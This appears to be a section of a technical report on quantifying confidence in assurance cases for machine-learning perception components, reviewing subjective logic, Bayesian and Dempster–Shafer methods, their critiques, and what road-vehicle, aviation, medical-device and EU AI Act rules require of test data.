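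The base rate matters only where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall in clear daylight stayed at 0.650, but in fog at dawn or dusk it rose from 0.217 to 0.283. For the one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, the opinion has an uncertainty of 0.667 and an expected recall of one third. That expected recall comes almost entirely from the prior. A larger prior weight would increase this influence. With $W=20$ and a base rate of 0.5, the expected recall for the 22 people in fog would be 0.36 instead of 0.25.

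The uncertainties may still be too low, because the method treats each person as an independent trial. The test set has 24,650 labelled people in at most 10,000 images, and people in the same image share light, blur and fog. If the 22 people in fog appeared in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 between detections in the same image, they would provide only as much information as about 12 independent trials, and the uncertainty would be 0.15 instead of 0.08. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in circumstances their conditions do not distinguish, such as dark clothing at night.

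Mistakes about the condition are more dangerous than the study suggests. When the car is unsure of the conditions, the method splits each result, for example counting 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry weather. To test the effect of wrong conditions, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daylight results into snow at night or fog at dawn or dusk. They report that this makes the conditions look more alike but does not lead to overconfidence, and that the uncertainty grows as more results move. Their own formula implies the opposite, because moving just 1% of the clear-daylight results, about 42 people, into the fog category would raise the expected recall there from 0.25 to 0.51 and cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. That would be enough to hide the detector's poor performance in fog, its worst condition.

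In a simulated test with eight conditions and 5,000 trials, the method recovered the failure rates that the researchers had set, but the true condition was always known in that test. The merged opinion also covers only the listed conditions, so doubt remains about whether the list is complete.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

An opinion based on a test goes out of date when the surroundings, the sensors or the traffic change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a monitor that repeatedly updates confidence in the claim that a traffic-cone detector performs well enough. In a driving simulator, the monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. It converts the ten results into an opinion, which it uses to update the existing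 opinion about the claim.

The update first fuses the new results with the old ones, as in an ordinary Bayesian calculation. It then moves some belief directly into disbelief, in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred. The researchers chose this penalty deliberately, because one bad frame hardly changes a count based on thousands of results. Suppose one frame in ten is a violation, so that the belief in a violation is 1/12. Moving the same share of the belief in the claim to disbelief would lower a belief of 0.95 to 0.87. Adding one failure and nine successes to the detector's 2,440 earlier results would alone lower the belief by only about 0.02 percentage points.

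The quick reaction is useful for an alarm, but the result no longer estimates the detector's success rate. With a penalty of this form, a violation late in a drive also lowers the final belief more than an early one, because fewer violation-free frames follow to offset it. Two drives with the same totals can therefore end with different beliefs.

The choice of what to count matters even more. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and its record would strengthen a claim that originally rested on a recall of 95.66%. The published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence in the cone detector. A stricter limit would easily fix the first problem, and leaving out frames with nothing to detect would easily fix the second. On a real road, the monitor would also need another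 source of data on where the cones are. The researchers leave the choice of limits and the assumption that successive windows are independent for further work.

### From the evidence to the top claim

An assurance case contains many claims, and confidence in the top claim depends on confidence in those below it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to every claim and piece of evidence, and a rule to every link. If a claim needs all of its supporting claims, the rule multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several safeguards is enough, the combined probability is higher than that of any single safeguard. If independent evidence supports the same claim, fusion adds the evidence together. Each link also needs two opinions, one on how likely the conclusion is if the support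 holds and one on how likely it is if the support does not hold.

In the paper's example, a system is acceptably safe if two hazards are under control. Three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 lead to an opinion of (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) about the top claim. Even if the evidence were beyond doubt, belief in the top claim would reach only 0.86, because every link is assigned an uncertainty of 0.05. The calculation shows doubt that a diagram of boxes and arrows hides, but the researchers chose the 0.05, and an argument with more steps would score lower simply because each extra link adds uncertainty.

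The rules for multiplying, for alternatives and for adding up evidence all require independent sources. In the example, two alternative safeguards with beliefs of 0.76 and 0.57 give a combined belief of about 0.90. If both relied on the same camera and failed together, the combined belief would be no more than 0.76. The researchers say that sources in real arguments are often not independent, for instance when several metrics come from the same data set, and they leave shared sources to later work.

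### Other ways to express confidence

Subjective logic developed partly from Dempster–Shafer theory, which also lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses that theory because it quantifies lack of knowledge explicitly, whereas Bayesian networks express all uncertainty as probability. The theory's weak point is its original rule for combining sources, which discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that glare caused a missed pedestrian, another is 99% sure that a dirty lens did, and each gives a software fault the remaining 1%. The rule assigns the software fault a belief of 100%, because it is the only cause that both experts allow. Herd and Burton cite Jøsang's defence that the rule suits experts who have truly excluded every other cause, and that subjective logic offers different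 rules for other situations.

A Bayesian network represents claims as variables and needs a table of probabilities for each one, given the variables that influence it. Its great advantage over a simple chain of discounts is that it can represent shared causes, such as a specification that affects both the software and the test of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build a network for software tests in which the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is right, may itself be wrong. In one version, software that fails its tests still has a 59% probability of being correct, which falls to 36% after they improve how the network models the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the input probabilities, as they admit, and they value such networks mainly for exploring how the answer changes with the assumptions. They also argue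 that nobody can generate a useful network automatically from an assurance case, because the case does not record which claims share a cause.

In qualitative methods, reviewers write down each reason a claim could be false, called a defeater, instead of assigning probabilities. The team then has to refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. In one method by Goodenough and colleagues, the team reports how many defeaters it has eliminated, for example three out of five. Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60% confidence, because the two that remain may matter more than the three that are gone. Defeaters are often the most useful format for a doubt such as whether a list is complete, because engineers can act on "Nobody has considered unlit roads" but not on an uncertainty of 0.1.

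Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, try to combine verbal judgement with calculation. Assessors choose grades such as "low" or "high", each of which stands for a range with soft edges. "High" fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Rules that a reviewer can read then set each claim's grade from the grades below it. They designed this because numerical methods are little used in practice. Engineers do not know whether a confidence of 0.93 is good enough, and others misread it as a 7% chance of failure. One Dempster–Shafer method also requires four numbers for every item of evidence and at least three for every step of the argument. But the one ready-made rule in *Certus* averages the grades, so nineteen items rated "very high" and one rated "zero" would still give "high". Users can write a stricter rule, such as taking the lowest grade.

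### The dispute over quantified confidence

This kind of masking is central to the best-known criticism of the field, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report also published as a journal article in 2017. They examined twelve techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods including Jøsang's opinions, and one used weighted averages. They repeated the published examples and then altered them to see whether the results stayed sensible. They found a case where the results did not for nine of the techniques, and had no suitable worked example to alter for the other three.

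In one example, a system had 21 hazards with good evidence that each was under control, and a Dempster–Shafer technique rated the sufficiency of the overall argument at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with strong evidence that it was not under control. The rating fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the technique. When they described nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the rating dropped to 0.079.

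In another of their examples, a Bayesian-network technique calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that its list of hazards was complete. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% changed the result to 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% changed the result to 86.4%. Someone almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still get a result of about 86% confidence in the system's safety.

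Graydon and Holloway found little evidence in favour of the techniques. Most papers offered a single example with a plausible result. One team compared its technique's results with the judgements of 31 students and found that they typically differed by about one grade on a five-point scale, but it had used the same judgements to set the technique's parameters. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that its technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system may enter service, though they did not conclude that the underlying theories were wrong. They also warned that people can trust a precise-looking number more than they should.

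One reply is to judge whether an argument is sound separately from how confident reviewers are in it, as in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for constructing assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby developed this into the most detailed answer to the criticism. Reviewers first look for defeaters and check that each conclusion follows from its support. They assign a number only if the argument passes. Strong evidence against a hazard's control would stop the review, so the calculation could never mask that hazard. For the example with the incomplete list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence in the list. The result is 76.5% for the original values and 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete. At 0.1% confidence in the list, it would be 0.09%, although reviewers would already have rejected that argument.

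The answer about the list is convincing, but the answer about masking depends on the reviewers' judgement, not on the arithmetic. If nineteen claims have 99% confidence and one has 70%, and the reviewers accept all twenty as true, the average is still 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that looking at the individual numbers would expose the weak claim. This is a good reason to publish the number for every claim, but it does little to justify relying on the overall average.

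They are less persuasive about arbitrary divisions of claims. With two claims at 95% and 50%, their averaging rule gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts at 95% each gives 90.9%. They call the example contrived, since each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. This is true of test campaigns, but a hazard can be divided without dividing the evidence for its control. Weighting each claim by its share of the total risk would solve the problem, because the ten parts would together have the same weight as the original claim, but it would require estimating those shares first.

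Multiplying probabilities has the reverse weakness. In the compositional method from 2026, one very doubtful claim makes the result low, so the other claims can't mask it. But twenty independent claims with a probability of 95% each give only 36%, and the result depends on how finely the author divided the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby gave up multiplication as their general rule for this reason.

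They defend numbers more broadly by pointing out that words can mislead too. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major failure. As a counterexample, they cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates over engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. They recommend using numbers to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence is worth its cost, but basing the decision about safety mainly on the review. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopted *Assurance 2.0* partly because it is presented as an answer to Graydon and Holloway. Bloomfield and Rushby note that few practitioners in surveys and interviews have shown much enthusiasm for quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions a single respondent who viewed them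 favourably. This respondent had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities.

The replies do not include the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Those experiments would test whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable but differently written arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Accident records are too sparse for the last test, but researchers could check discounting on ordinary test data. They could take a large labelled collection, remove a tenth of the conditions, calculate discounted 95% intervals from what remains, and see whether those intervals contain the recall on the full collection about 95% of the time.

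## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

A rule about test evidence can set a number, such as a maximum share of wrong labels, require the manufacturer to choose and justify one, or require only a description of what the manufacturer did. The main standards and regulatory documents for road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices set no number for label accuracy, representativeness, coverage or the use of synthetic data. Most require the manufacturer to justify its choice, and several of the most detailed documents are still drafts.

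### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for instance when a camera system fails to detect a pedestrian in fog. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and uses it to derive a validation target, such as the number of hours the car must drive without a dangerous misperception. The manufacturer must justify both the criterion and the choice of test roads.

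The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Manufacturers test the known hazardous scenarios and must argue that the unknown ones add little risk. The standard therefore requires coverage, but it doesn't specify what share of combinations to test or set a limit on the total probability of unseen scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine-learning components in vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it derive requirements for their data sets from the component's safety requirements, analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, and check the finished data against the data set requirements. They have to consider label accuracy, completeness and representativeness, but they set the limits themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 is not law. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that ISO must withdraw or turn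 into a full standard within six years.

Binding rules are most specific about simulation. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer who offers simulated tests as evidence must show that the simulation is credible in terms of its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. To do this, the manufacturer records where the input data came from, checks the code, finds out which inputs affect the result most, compares simulated with physical tests, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. The manufacturer also proposes how closely the simulated and physical results must agree, and the approval authority judges whether that is close enough. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, similarly requires evidence of a simulator's validity, including "correlation of the outcome with physical tests".

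If a manufacturer compares only the number of failures in physical and simulated tests, an assessor might accept similar totals even when the failures occur in different cases, as they did in the model-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

The EU regulation gives one figure for the vehicle as a whole, an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, which is more than three years for a thousand cars running day and night. The regulation does not divide the figure among components.

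In January 2026, a UN working party sent an agreed draft of a global regulation on automated driving to its parent body for a vote planned for June. The regulation is built around a safety case.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets out "learning assurance", a development process in which the applicant writes requirements for the data, checks the data against them, and then does the same for the trained model. The paper is guidance, not law. It states that acceptable levels for model metrics such as robustness "are to be defined and documented by the applicant".

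The applicant has to write annotation requirements and verify that the labelled data satisfy them. EASA lists likely causes of error, including manual annotation, faulty sensors and reliance on a single source, but gives no tolerable error rate. An applicant that buys labels from a supplier still decides what quality the supplier must reach.

EASA expects evidence that the data are representative, meaning "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". Applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of simple quantities, such as altitude or time of day, with the expected distribution. EASA warns that such quantities may not describe images in enough depth, because nobody can list every possible background.

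One suggested way to check completeness, which roughly corresponds to coverage, is to divide the operating domain into multidimensional boxes and count the data points in each. Another is to project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and look for clusters and empty spaces. The data should fill this plot evenly, which conflicts with representativeness whenever some conditions are rarer than others. If a car does 30% of its driving at night, a test set split evenly between day and night images does not match that share. Applicants can resolve this by keeping two test sets or by reweighting one, but they have to decide which purpose each set serves.

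EASA also asks for an independent test set, which for safety-related uses means one that has "no common data point" with the training data. Taken literally, that condition is too weak. Two recordings of the same street on different days share no data point, but a model trained on one can still have an advantage when tested on the other, as Poh and colleagues found. EASA is stricter about repeated testing. If developers change the data or the training after a poor result, they may need a new test set.

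EASA allows synthetic data to fill gaps, such as at or beyond the limits of normal flight, but says the test set should be "ideally collected from real data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate". It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more exact calculation. Their test data can come entirely from that calculation, because that is what they have to reproduce.

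### Bounds that are too wide to use

EASA comes closest to requiring a calculation in its objective that applicants "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap between the error rate measured during development and the error rate in operation. The Concept Paper gives a classical example, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{gap}<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

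Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With 100 million training examples and a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for image recognition, the formula gives a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take about 17 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large networks are often too wide to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

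It therefore points to bounds calculated from a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard inequality limits the gap between the measured and true error rates to about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound is much tighter when failures are rare. In practice, meeting this objective means ordinary testing on a large test set, with the same assumption that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs met in operation.

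EASA hoped a two-year research project would supply better methods. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) is the final report of that project, which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out. The team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging data sets. They tried the most promising ones on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks, which were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from images, and advising drones on how to avoid collisions.

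More than fifteen factors affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and none of the tested methods could isolate even some of them. The methods gave only vague information, which experts had to interpret. They worked to varying degrees on tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the operating domain to plan the data and the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in it. This is sensible advice for collecting data, but it doesn't give assessors a threshold for accepting a data set.

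The project found that some generalisation measures based on the size of a network's weights were negatively correlated with how well the model did on new data, so anyone relying on them would tend to choose the worse model. The report also lists common mistakes that no generalisation bound corrects, such as splitting the data badly or choosing a metric that does not suit the task.

### Aviation rules in progress

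EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June (EASA, 2026), and the consultation on this draft closed in August. A separate draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments on it closed in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving on to requirements for particular domains.

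The industry standard that should turn these objectives into a detailed process is also a draft. The American engineering society SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 their committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow by mid-2027.

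The first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in use. Aviation grades components from A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. Pai's airfield-sign detector, whose failure counts as minor, would fall within this limit.

The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and also state that a finished model is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets a requirement that tolerates some errors. The requirement must then include a failure rate, which developers derive from the system's safety analysis because the standard does not supply one.

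### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding rules for some types of device. For several kinds of software that mark suspicious findings in medical images, the test set must include enough cases from "important cohorts", such as patients with certain other diseases or images from certain scanners, to estimate performance and a confidence interval for each cohort. This is one of the clearest coverage requirements in the three fields. It sets no minimum number of cases, but a manufacturer with only three cases from one scanner would have to show a very wide confidence interval for that scanner.

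Final FDA guidance on such software, last updated in 2022, discourages developers from using the same test data repeatedly. Under the guidance, developers who want to do so should restrict access to the data and record every use, much as the team guarding a sequestered test set does.

The broader document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation". It recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference labels, which the FDA calls the reference standard, and how uncertain those labels are. If clinicians supplied the labels, the FDA also asks how much they disagreed. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize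 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

None of these documents states what share of a test set may be synthetic. The FDA's final 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer simulation covers models built on physical principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning. A manufacturer who wants to use synthetic scans as test evidence therefore has to justify this case by case.

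In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper has even less force than a draft, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it sets no current expectations. It proposes to examine these devices somewhat as medical schools examine doctors, first with benchmarks outside the clinic and then with clinical confirmation. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for the second stage, which range from tests on past data from real patients, through silent trials alongside normal care, to a full prospective study. Synthetic cases could be among the benchmarks, but the proposal would still require evidence from real or clinically representative conditions.

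### The four points compared

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Medical devices (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Justified choice of requirement | Justified choice of requirement | Description of the reference standard and its uncertainty (draft) |
| Representativeness | Justified choice of test conditions | Justified choice, with statistical tests where possible | Justified match to the intended patients |
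| Coverage | Argument that unknown hazards add little risk | Justified choice, mostly by expert judgement | Enough cases from each important cohort, for some devices |
| Synthetic data | Allowed if credible and compared with physical tests | Allowed as a complement to real data | Case-by-case justification |

The fields differ most on synthetic data, partly because they differ in what they can test physically. A car manufacturer can stage a braking test on a track and repeat it in a simulator, but a hospital cannot give a patient the same tumour with and without another disease, so it has no matching real scan to compare with a generated one.

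### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across industries. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training and test data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", in view of the system's purpose. The appliedAI Institute's *Content breakdown High Risk Requirements* lists, among the requirements, examining the data for bias, identifying gaps and deciding how to address them, and documenting how people labelled and cleaned the data. The provider and the assessor have to decide what counts as "sufficiently" representative and "to the best extent possible".

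The act has no separate test for synthetic data in general. The German engineering association VDE argues that providers must check synthetic data for quality, bias and representativeness too. This reading is reasonable because Article 10 makes no exception for synthetic data, but it does not settle whether a synthetic image is realistic enough for the model under test.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law on which the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The second date is the relevant one for most medical devices.

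Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. This is why EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the act that contains Article 10.

### From a data requirement to a claim with evidence

Whatever the legal text requires, someone has to show that a data set is good enough for the particular component it supports. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, sets out how to do this. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it. Each stage produces part of the assurance case. SMIRK's safety demonstration followed this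 method.

Every stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with gaps for project details. Engineers fill in the gaps and attach evidence to the lowest claims. The notation marks any claim that still has a gap or lacks support, so a reviewer can see what is missing.

The data stage turns each safety requirement into requirements on the data. The AMLAS guidance groups these under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the traffic-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use as their example, the resulting claims might look like this:

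| Property | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images show what the car's own camera would see | Records of the camera, its mounting and the roads |
| Completeness | The images include every listed combination of distance, light and weather | A count for each combination |
| Accuracy | At most 0.1% of signs have a missing or wrong label | Independent relabelling of a random sample |
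| Balance | Rare signs appear often enough to test | A count for each type of sign |

The argument must also claim that these requirements are the right ones, since a data set can meet every requirement on a bad list, and that the verification data are independent of development. If verification shows that the detector misses signs in low sun, the engineers add low sun to the requirements and collect more images.

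AMLAS makes the data hard to overlook, but it does not determine whether 0.1% is strict enough. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim depends on the component's role in the system, so a general figure would make little sense. A numerical budget like the one for stop signs can provide a specific figure and justify it.

### Goals or thresholds

Nearly all these texts are goal-based, meaning they state what the evidence must establish and let the applicant choose the method. The main argument for this approach is that machine-learning components differ widely. Developers can compute a test set for a drone's collision-avoidance model from its exact reference tables, but they need images from the street to test a pedestrian detector, so one threshold for both would be arbitrary. Methods also change faster than regulations, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's proposed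 requirements as technology-independent for this reason.

High-level objectives leave everyone involved uncertain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's guidance for setting such objectives with little explanation of how to meet them. Two assessors can disagree about whether the same list of driving conditions is complete, and MLEAP found no tool that would settle the disagreement. An assessor can also be too easily satisfied. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe.

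A fixed threshold is easier to check and harder to argue away, but a product can meet it without achieving what it was meant to ensure. Volkswagen's diesel cars met US emission limits in the laboratory while some emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road, because their software detected the test. A threshold can also mislead when nobody cheats. The MLEAP project aimed for 95% accuracy in finding damage on aircraft, but if only 3 in 100 images show damage, a system that never reports any is 97% accurate. Even a limit on missing labels would have to define in detail which objects count, because the rate depends heavily on that choice, as it did in KITTI.

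Some thresholds avoid this problem because they apply to the evidence instead of the component. A regulator could require a confidence bound with every failure rate, an audit of randomly chosen labels, or real tests matching a random sample of simulated ones, without deciding in advance what result is good enough. The US rule on cohorts already requires a confidence interval for each group without prescribing its width.

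EASA advises applicants to set requirements for their methods of checking representativeness before they choose a method, to avoid "a posteriori justification or confirmation bias". A rule could apply the same approach to tests by requiring the applicant to state the failure rate, the permitted label errors and the list of conditions beforehand, and the assessor to accept or reject them at that point. The rule could remain goal-based, and the result would be as easy to check as one measured against a fixed threshold. Neither side could adjust the target to fit the result, although the assessor might still accept a target that is too weak.
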